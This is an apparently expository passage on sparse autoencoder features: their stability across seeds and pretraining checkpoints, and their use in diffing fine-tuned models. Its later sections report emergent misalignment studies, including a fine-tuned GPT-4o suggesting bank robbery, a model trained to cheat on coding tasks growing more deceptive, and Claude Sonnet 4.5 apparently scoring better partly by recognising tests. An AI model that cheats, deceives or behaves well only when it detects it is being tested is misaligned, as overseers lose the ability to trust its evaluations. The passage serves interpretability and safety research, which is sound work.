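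The GPT-2 audit would suit a direct test. The output of layer 7 is the input to layer 8, so if both studies number the layers from zero, Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 SAEs on activations from the same point in the model as the audit. Someone could run the audit's 300 prompts through each of these SAEs and count how many contain a feature that separates failures from successes as well as the original feature did. The share that do would give a reappearance probability for the association itself, without matching decoder directions. Repeating the ablation in each SAE would then show whether the original negative result was specific to one SAE.

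### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a type of SAE that varies less between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
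| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. At similar sparsity, the SAE types with fewer unstable features also reconstruct the activations less well. The same trade-off appears within TopK, where reducing $k$ to 32 cuts the share of unstable features to 5.3 per cent but lowers explained variance to 0.862. However, SAEs with the same explained variance can differ in stability. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features per token and a TopK SAE with 80 both had an explained variance of 0.902, but 3.8 per cent of the JumpReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 11.8 per cent of the TopK SAE's.

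Pooling takes features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the dictionaries from different seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities. They used these to start a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mixed:

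- The accuracy of the best single feature for a concept rose from 0.656 to 0.673.
- The average score for automatically generated labels rose from 0.818 to 0.850.
- A test of whether ablation removes a misleading correlation fell from 0.269 to 0.258.
- A test of whether ablation affects only the intended category fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

The main drawback of pooling is the computing power it needs, since every source SAE requires its own full training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same point about combining results across seeds in general. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate the new dictionary. The extra training made some of the chosen features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Pooling also favours common features by design, so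 it may discard the rare ones that a particular behavioural test needs.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live features that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Live features are those whose encoder and decoder vectors still point in somewhat similar directions. The success rate of steering with features that had a usable label also rose, from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent.

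But the penalty left about 90 per cent of the dictionary's features dead. In the comparison used for steering, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to around 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would behave much the same, but they didn't train one.

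The steering result has a similar problem. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE received a usable label, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with the penalty did, and the researchers steered only with labelled features. If the other 115 had all failed, the success rate would have been 8.0 per cent, only slightly above the original 6.3. The SAEs without the penalty also agreed unusually badly, with fewer than 10 per cent of their features having a counterpart by decoder direction, far less than in any model that Delisle and Tan tested. The penalty might help less where agreement is already reasonable.

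A very small dictionary leaves less room for disagreement between seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations over each sentence of a model's reasoning and trained an SAE on these averages, using only 15 features for a model with 7 billion parameters. Across five seeds, 93.3 per cent of the features (equivalent to 14 of the 15) had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the average cosine was 0.886.

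Fifteen features can describe a sentence's function, but they are too few to include a separate feature for one word or a rare topic, and averaging over a sentence weakens any signal that appears on a single token. This method would suit a join that tests whether wrong answers contain less checking than right ones, but it would probably have missed the word "keys" in the GPT-2 audit.

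## Sameness over pretraining: following a feature between checkpoints

To follow a feature through pretraining, a researcher usually has to compare SAEs trained on different checkpoints. If a feature in an earlier SAE has no match in a later one, it may have disappeared from the model, or it may only be missing from the later SAE's dictionary. The second explanation is always a serious possibility, because even when two SAEs are trained on the same checkpoint, half of the features in one can lack a match in the other.

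### The seed baseline

The way to separate the two explanations is to measure how often features find a match when the model stays the same. Let $b$ be the share of features with a match in an SAE trained from another seed at the same checkpoint, and $m$ the share with a match in an SAE trained at a later checkpoint. Suppose feature $i$ has reappearance probability $p_i$ when only the SAE seed changes, and the later model still represents the same thing with probability $s_i$. If the two are independent for each feature, then over a dictionary of $M$ features

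$$b = \frac1M\sum_i p_i, \qquad m = \frac1M\sum_i p_i s_i, \qquad \frac{m}{b} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The ratio $m/b$ estimates the fraction of features that survived the change in the model. For example, if the match rate between checkpoints ($m$) is 40 per cent and the match rate between two seeds at one checkpoint ($b$) is 50 per cent, the ratio is 0.8. The estimated loss from the change in the model is then 20 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent that $m$ alone would suggest. If $b$ is also 40 per cent, there is no evidence that the model lost any features.

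The ratio gives more weight to features that SAEs find easily, and it is uninformative about features that almost never reappear. The baseline can also differ between checkpoints. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights than in the trained model, so researchers should measure $b$ at both checkpoints.

The chance of losing track of a feature grows with each checkpoint. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.75 has only a 24 per cent chance of five matches in a row, even if the model never changes, while one with a probability of 0.95 has a 77 per cent chance. A search for long-lived features will therefore favour those that SAEs find easily.

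### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use a method called SAE-Track to follow features without matching them between checkpoints. They train an SAE from random weights at the model's first checkpoint, then use each finished SAE as the starting point for the next one, so each feature keeps its number throughout. The later SAEs also need less training. In one example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million.

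The justification is that one training update barely changes the activations. Xu and colleagues prove that the change is smaller than $\epsilon$ if the learning rate is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how fast the activations change with the weights. But most of Pythia's published checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so the proof only guarantees a change smaller than $1{,}000\epsilon$ between those neighbouring checkpoints.

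SAE-Track imposes a lot of continuity between checkpoints, because a feature that receives few updates stays close to where it was, even if the model no longer uses that direction. A feature's meaning can also change while its number stays the same. One feature fired at first on the word "firm" in every sense, including "hold firm", but by the end it fired mainly on companies. Other features moved to a different word. In these cases the model may have reorganised, or SAE training may have repurposed a spare feature.

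Xu and colleagues' main finding is that a feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has settled, and stabilises only late in training. They judged each feature's meaning by reading the passages that activated it most strongly, and considered the feature formed once that meaning stayed the same until the end of training. They then compared its decoder direction at each checkpoint with its final direction.

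Although SAE-Track favours continuity, the drift it finds doesn't necessarily come from the model, because an SAE's directions can also move while the SAE itself is still training. In the Pythia-410M example, the later SAEs received about 800 million tokens in total, far more than the first. The right baseline would be to keep training one SAE on a single frozen checkpoint, with the same number of extra tokens, and measure how far its directions move. Xu and colleagues don't report this, though they acknowledge in an appendix that training an SAE twice on the same activations can produce different features.

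In their own control, they ran the method backwards, from an SAE for the final checkpoint towards the first. The overall pattern stayed the same, so it isn't caused by early features using up the dictionary before later ones can form. But the backward run also inherits weights, so it can't show how much of the continuity comes from inheritance.

Another of their measures depends less on the SAE, because it uses only the final one, and only to select tokens. For each feature, they take the 25 tokens that activate it most at the end of training and measure how similar the model's activations on those tokens were at earlier checkpoints, compared with random tokens. Features for single words score high from the start, while scores for broader concepts rise gradually. The selection still favours tokens whose activations happen to be similar at the end of training, so some of the rise might appear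 even without any real development.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters. If $x_c$ is a token's activation vector at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

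$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, but all checkpoints share one set of feature activations $f$. A feature therefore fires on the same tokens, at the same strength, at every checkpoint, and only its decoder vector can change. If that vector is close to zero at some checkpoint, the feature contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of that checkpoint's model activations.

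In a join, the feature's column is therefore the same for every checkpoint, so its correlation with failure can change only if the model fails on different items. Computing the column also requires all the checkpoints, because $f$ sums contributions from each of them.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, relaxed the constraint. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use the same rule and spell it out. A feature with shared activation $z$ counts as active at checkpoint $t$ only if

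$$z\,\lVert d^{(t)} \rVert > \theta ,$$

where $d^{(t)}$ is its decoder vector at that checkpoint and $\theta$ its threshold. It can now appear, grow and disappear. But at each checkpoint it fires wherever $z$ exceeds $\theta/\lVert d^{(t)}\rVert$, so the set of tokens at one checkpoint always contains, or lies inside, the set at any other. Such a feature could follow "firm" as it narrows to companies. It couldn't follow a feature that moves to a new word, and the crosscoder would have to represent that as two features, one fading and one emerging.

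Ge and colleagues used this method and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex patterns emerging later. The dates when features form are probably more trustworthy than their apparent continuity between checkpoints, which the method partly creates. The choice of seed also matters. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders from three seeds and averaged the reconstruction results, which doesn't test whether the same features recur across seeds.

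### Separate SAEs and features that last

The remaining option is to train an independent SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. This imposes the least continuity because no weights carry over, but it also does nothing to limit disagreement between the SAEs, which is why He and colleagues rejected it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used this method to follow features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

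They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on four layers at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They ran all the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and matched features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 between their activations. They called a feature a "persistent carrier" if it had a chain of matches covering at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

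A correlation threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. Two features that each fire on 100 of the 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength, reach it if they share just over half of those tokens. After two such matches, the first and last features in a chain might have hardly any tokens in common. Stecher and colleagues compare the carriers directly with their final firing patterns, and the correlation is already high at step 1,000, so most of the carriers don't seem to have changed this much.

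Stecher and colleagues conclude that a model's lasting features are set in the first 1 per cent of training, before it can predict text well. Of the eventual carriers, 73 per cent in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one were present by step 1,000. But a carrier has to cover four checkpoints, so the definition excludes any feature that first appears after step 40,000. They also report that all 37 carriers present at all six checkpoints existed at step 1,000, which must be true because step 1,000 is one of the six.

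A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked future carriers above other features with an AUROC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. In the smaller model, however, only 4 of the 37 true carriers were among its 37 highest-ranked features. This is about nine times better than chance but far too inaccurate to identify individual carriers.

The number of carriers is hard to reconcile with another of the study's figures. Among the quarter of features with the most varied firing patterns at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43 per cent reportedly lasted to the end. That would be about 340 features, but only 37 carriers span all the checkpoints, so the carriers must have passed some further test. A caption in the appendix lists the criteria as "persistent, root-level, monotonically sharpening decoder", which is more than the definition in the main text requires.

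How the carriers were selected matters for the claim that firing patterns settle before directions do. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the carriers' firing patterns changed little, while their decoder directions started out almost unrelated to the final ones and gradually approached them. But Stecher and colleagues selected the carriers for stable firing patterns and did not require stable directions. If they also selected for decoders that sharpen over time, that would partly explain the gradual approach.

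Differences between independent SAEs in a feature's direction could widen the gap further. Xu and colleagues, whose SAEs inherit their weights, also found that directions settle late, which makes the general pattern more believable. Measuring how much of the drift comes from the model would require knowing how similar the directions of matched features are across two seeds at step 143,000. Stecher and colleagues don't report this similarity, or the match rate between seeds at any checkpoint.

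### What removing the lasting features costs

Stecher and colleagues then removed all the carriers at once, across the four layers, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. They compared the carriers with two other groups of similar size. "Non-persistent roots" are broad features whose tokens largely cover those of at least ten narrower features, but which lasted for fewer than four checkpoints. "Matched leaves" cover no narrower features, and fire about as often as the carriers. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, with 95 per cent intervals:

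| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 makes the correct token about 2.5 times less likely on average, so the carriers clearly matter to the smaller model. It is less clear that they matter more than the non-persistent roots, since the two intervals overlap widely. In the larger model, the rise is much larger for the carriers than for either comparison group.

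However, in the larger model, Pythia-410M, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots, which position in the hierarchy can't explain. Stecher and colleagues included the leaves as a baseline whose removal should have almost no effect, and this held in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing about 50 leaves, which have no special place in the hierarchy, did almost half as much damage as removing the carriers. The headline 91-fold gap between carriers and leaves comes from Pythia-160M alone and divides by a number indistinguishable from zero, while the gap in Pythia-410M is about twofold.

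Persistence may not be the cause either. A long chain of matches selects for features that SAEs find easily, and Gerasimov and colleagues showed that features which recur across seeds contribute more to a model's predictions. Removing carriers might therefore do a lot of damage because they are the kind of feature every SAE learns, whatever their history. To test this, one could train several SAEs at step 143,000 and remove the features that recur in all of them. If the damage is the same, the earlier checkpoints aren't needed to explain it.

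In Pythia-160M, almost all the damage also comes from features without a clear interpretation. Removing the 19 carriers with poor labels, which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding, raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the 32 with good labels raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). A join relies on features with meaningful labels, so this result gives little reason to favour long-lived features when explaining a model's errors.

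Stecher and colleagues also replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.61 nats in the two models, slightly more than removing the carriers did. They take this as evidence that the carriers get most of their importance from the gradual adjustment of their directions. But the old directions are almost unrelated to the final ones, so the swap deletes the feature's contribution and adds an equally large one in the wrong direction. Swapping directions between two SAEs trained at the same checkpoint could produce the same result if the directions differed enough.

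### Short training and missing rare features

The SAEs in this study had very little training, only 4,000 steps on batches of 64. That is 256,000 activation vectors, although an appendix gives 128,000. Each SAE for the smaller model had 49,152 features, with 32 active per token, so the average feature was active on fewer than 170 training tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues tested SAEs trained on about 20 times as much data, on a different model. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same counterpart in the reference SAE for 66.6 per cent of features, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.454. SAEs with little training can learn recognisable versions of many features without getting their directions right. This suggests that Stecher and colleagues were sensible to match features by activations, but it also makes their results about directions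 the least secure part of their study.

The study includes one test of additional SAE training, which is its best example of how to tell changes in the model from changes in the SAE. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last recorded layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39. An SAE with ten times as much training had 38 active features at the end, compared with 37 for the original. The residual stream also changed, as its largest activations shrank by a factor of seven and its effective rank fell from 84 to 28 and then to 13. These measurements don't involve an SAE, so the loss of features must at least partly reflect a change in the model. The model's overall loss kept falling throughout, and a behavioural test might not have detected anything unusual.

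The study also leaves out rare features, because it counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5 per cent of tokens (100 of the 20,000). In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, even the features that recur across seeds fire less often than this on average, and those that don't recur are rarer still. At the end of training, 2,408 features in Pythia-160M passed the threshold, about 1.2 per cent of the features in the four dictionaries. A feature whose firing rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent can count as dead even if its role in the model hasn't changed.

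Such a threshold makes it easier to estimate correlations from 20,000 tokens. But the features that joins select are often rare, like those Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited in their multiple-choice study, and we can't tell from the results on carriers how long such features last.

In an appendix, Stecher and colleagues repeat the analysis with three more "independent initialisations" for the smaller model and two for the larger one. They don't specify whether the SAEs or the language models were given new seeds, although the SAEs seem more likely. The number of carriers varied by at most 12 per cent, and the gap in importance between carriers and non-persistent roots in Pythia-410M appeared every time. This is useful evidence that the procedure reliably yields about 50 features that matter. But they don't report whether the runs found the same carriers, and two runs could each yield 50 with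 none in common.

### Other model seeds and architectures

Decoder directions are at least roughly comparable between checkpoints of one training run, because the residual stream changes gradually. Separately trained models have no shared coordinates, so comparing their features requires either activations on the same text or a method that learns how the two spaces correspond. A crosscoder could learn this correspondence, since it has separate weights for each model.

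The similarities found across models so far are mostly in the general course of development. Xu and colleagues saw word features precede concept features in three sizes of Pythia and two of GPT-2, though in one GPT-2 model nearly all activations pointed the same way early in training, which disrupted the tracking. Bayazit and colleagues found a shift from features for particular word fragments to more grammatical ones in both Pythia and OLMo. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. These patterns could recur even if one model's features had no individual counterparts in another.

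According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that SAE features span similar spaces in different language models. As with SAEs trained from different seeds, however, two dictionaries can span the same space without sharing any features. Similar spaces are therefore a reason to expect that a probe on many features could be rebuilt in another model, but not that a particular named feature will exist in that model.

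### Following the link to behaviour

Bayazit and colleagues come closest to tracking a feature's connection with a behavioural outcome. They tested whether models choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, and estimated how much each crosscoder feature contributes to that choice at each checkpoint. For a prompt $x$, let

$$g(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

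The feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in $g$ when its activation goes to zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it from gradients instead of ablating every feature, and then compute each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{\lvert \text{IE}_c \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \text{IE}_{c'} \rvert}.$$

These are the shares for four features of Pythia-1B, at checkpoints where the model had seen 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

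| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| words containing "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on these tasks rose from near chance to above 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same, but the most influential features kept changing. An evaluator who linked agreement to a feature at 4 billion tokens could therefore find a different feature responsible at 286 billion, with no change in the score to indicate the switch.

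To check the estimates, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, and compared the effects at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, on sentences with a distracting noun, the ratio of the effects at 128 million and 1 billion tokens had a rank correlation of 0.934 with RelIE and 0.316 with the relative length of the decoder vectors, the usual measure of whether a crosscoder feature belongs to one checkpoint. The gap was generally much smaller in other comparisons, and in a few on OLMo-1B the relative decoder length had the higher correlation.

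RelIE also discards the sign and size of a feature's effect, which a join requires. It uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a share of 0.5 for each. Shares are relative, so a feature with a tiny effect throughout can look as persistent as one with a large effect.

The timing may be misleading too, because a feature affects the answer only through the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, and that matrix is itself still learning. He and colleagues give an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "is". If one takes the same hidden state and applies the unembedding from the end of training, the preference switches to "are". The state already contained the information, but the model couldn't yet express it. For a token with unembedding vector $w$ and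 a hidden state $h$, the change in logit between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w ,$$

and only the first term comes from the hidden state alone.

In Pythia, He and colleagues found that the unembedding reorganises most between step 512 and about step 1,600, around the first 1 per cent of training. Pythia sees about 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens correspond to steps 500 and 2,000, just before and just after this period. Some of the features that seem to gain influence between those two checkpoints may already have been present at the first, but with little effect on the output until the unembedding changed. One could check this by putting the later unembedding into the earlier checkpoint and recomputing the effects.

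He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Faster learning let the model express the information sooner and had little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result fits the explanation.

Ge and colleagues likewise report causal connections between the development of features and performance on downstream tasks. In the other two studies, Xu and colleagues do not measure task performance, and Stecher and colleagues measure only the loss on ordinary text. None of the four studies shows that a link between a feature and behaviour lasts, because none tests whether a feature that separates a model's failures from its successes at one checkpoint still separates them at a later one.

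The GPT-2 audit could be extended across checkpoints. Xu and colleagues used a public collection that includes five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, with 609 checkpoints each. A researcher could run the same 300 prompts through several checkpoints of each copy, train two SAEs with different seeds on each checkpoint, and record how well the best feature in each SAE separates failures from successes. The two SAEs at each checkpoint would provide the seed baseline, and the five copies would show whether the failure on "keys" is specific to one training run.

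## Fine-tuning: joining a change in behaviour to a change in features

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A short run changes the residual stream much less than pretraining does, so researchers often apply one SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning instead of matching features between dictionaries. They can then join features to an outcome that differs between the two models rather than between prompts. For example, the fine-tuned model might give dangerous advice where the original doesn't.

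The procedure is a form of model diffing. The researcher runs both models on the same texts, encodes both sets of activations with the same SAE, and computes the change in each feature's mean activation over the $T$ tokens:

$$\Delta_i = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_i\big(x_t^{\text{after}}\big) - f_i\big(x_t^{\text{before}}\big)\Big].$$

She then ranks the features by $\Delta_i$ and steers with the top ones to see which change the behaviour. Both models should process the same text. If each processed its own replies, a feature for insults could activate more simply because the fine-tuned model had written more insults.

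The ranking alone is very weak evidence because it compares only two models, so every feature that rises correlates perfectly with the change in behaviour, including features for the topic and format of the fine-tuning data. Comparing several fine-tuned models helps, but only steering can test which features influence the behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A team at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used model diffing to look for the cause. (This is a different group from the one that traced GPT-2's circuit for naming the indirect object.)

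They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts. A second model graded an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to misaligned replies in general, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

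The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a full written answer, so Wang and colleagues take the o3-mini result as a sign that the model already has some representation of broad misalignment that training can easily activate.

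To look for it, they trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training, because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining. The SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The fine-tuned model was therefore two training stages removed from the model the SAE was trained on.

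They ranked features by their average rise across nine models fine-tuned on the obviously wrong datasets and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, adjusting the strength for the promising ones so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Ten features produced the most misalignment. Each feature's number is its place in the ranking by average rise.

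### The persona features

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it responds most to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. One of these, feature 89, responds to long passages of satirical bad advice. Steering negatively with the ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

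These results suggest how fine-tuning on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour more broadly. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and a model may learn to represent them in order to predict it. Fine-tuning on wrong answers favours any change that makes wrong answers more likely, and amplifying a malicious or sarcastic character is one such change. This also makes the character's other habits more likely. Consistent with this account, some o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers referred in their written reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or something similar.

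Wang and colleagues chose the ten features out of 1,000 for their effect under positive steering, so some of that effect may be due to chance. The suppression results are better evidence because they were not used to choose the features. How much a feature rose was also a poor guide to its influence. Features are numbered by the size of their rise, and features 401 and 573 made the final list while none of the first nine did.

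The title's claim that persona features "control" emergent misalignment is also slightly too simple. Steering with feature 10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed a mixture of misbehaviours that no single feature reproduced. Models trained on obviously wrong answers activated feature 55, for sarcasm in fiction, more than those trained on subtly wrong ones, and gave more absurd answers. This is consistent with feature 55 causing the absurdity, but the comparison used only one fine-tuning seed per dataset.

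### Detection and re-alignment

Across these datasets, the rise in feature 10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, even with a single prompt. It could also serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, feature 10 rose substantially with only 5 per cent incorrect data, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent incorrect data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Feature 10 was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main test too, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

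Feature 10 was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, whether good or bad, even though these models gave some misaligned replies and many incoherent ones. The researchers think this misalignment is a separate effect, because fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned once they excluded models that were too incoherent. Still, someone who monitored only feature 10 would have missed this effect.

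An auditor may not know which misbehaviour to test for. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read every label. The auditor would still need a test of the behaviour to confirm the features' influence by steering.

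The researchers also largely reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code model further. After 35 steps with four examples per step, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned if the examples were secure code, and 0.5 per cent if they were correct health advice. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviours hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The recovery with both kinds of example fits the persona account, since a few good answers in any field could favour a better character, but the experiment didn't depend on the SAE.

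Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit because they already knew the misbehaviour, a model could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was brief. Anthropic has tried something similar on the much longer post-training of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's system card, from September 2025, compares SAE features between early and late snapshots on prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. Features for fake or suspicious situations were among those that became more active. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some tests, so some of the improvement in its test results may have come from recognising the tests.

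### Subtracting a model tuned on good advice

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice has also seen a great deal of medicine. Suppose that a feature for medical terms rises by 2.0 and a persona feature by 0.5. The medical feature will rank higher, although it has nothing to do with the harm. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over several fields. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with it more directly by fine-tuning a second model on *good* advice from the same field and using it as the point of comparison:

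$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}},$$

where $Z_i$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ in each model. If the medical feature rises by 2.0 in both models, it drops out. If the persona feature rises by only 0.1 in the model given good advice, a difference of 0.4 remains.

They fine-tuned four open-weight models on medical, legal and security advice and used public SAEs. From the 200 features with the largest positive and negative shifts in each field, they picked about 30 per model by reading the labels, favouring those for jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm, refusal and the like. They then steered with these and scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions:

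| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The last column takes the highest rate from the results for the three fields. The study's own summary gives slightly lower figures for Llama and Qwen.)

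The best feature in Gemma 3, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, closely resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Finding a similar feature in a different model, with a different SAE, is a stronger replication than another run on GPT-4o would have been.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features chosen at random from the same pool of 200. At their best coherent strength, these features produced an average misalignment rate of between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by label. Within the selected set, the size of a feature's shift was not correlated with how well it steered. Once the ranking had reduced the candidates to 200, it was therefore mainly the labels that identified the influential features. Even so, about four in five of the selected features failed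 to steer the models towards misalignment, so a label that suggests misalignment does not prove that a feature is influential.

Steering with several features could also restore good behaviour. Fine-tuning had weakened a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant, and strengthening that feature cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across all the fields. Causing a behaviour by steering with a feature doesn't show that fine-tuning caused it through the same feature.

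In the rest of the study, Vetter and colleagues examined what kind of text these features respond to. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's mean activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one feature at a time, and the feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases. In eight of these, the feature was among the 200 whose activation rose most.

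Yet training on such documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. The researchers also made a question-and-answer version of the data. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a question to match each document, and GPT-4o-mini tidied the human text. The highest misalignment rate with this version was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. A persona feature can therefore become more active without the misbehaviour that accompanied it in other models. This weakens the case for using such features to warn of misalignment, at least when the fine-tuning data are ordinary web text.

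New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes did have an effect, with up to 10.4 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned at an acceptable level of coherence. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent under the same settings. The themes therefore matter, but so does either the form of the answers or some property of model-written text, and the experiment can't separate those two.

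### A persona subspace found in advance

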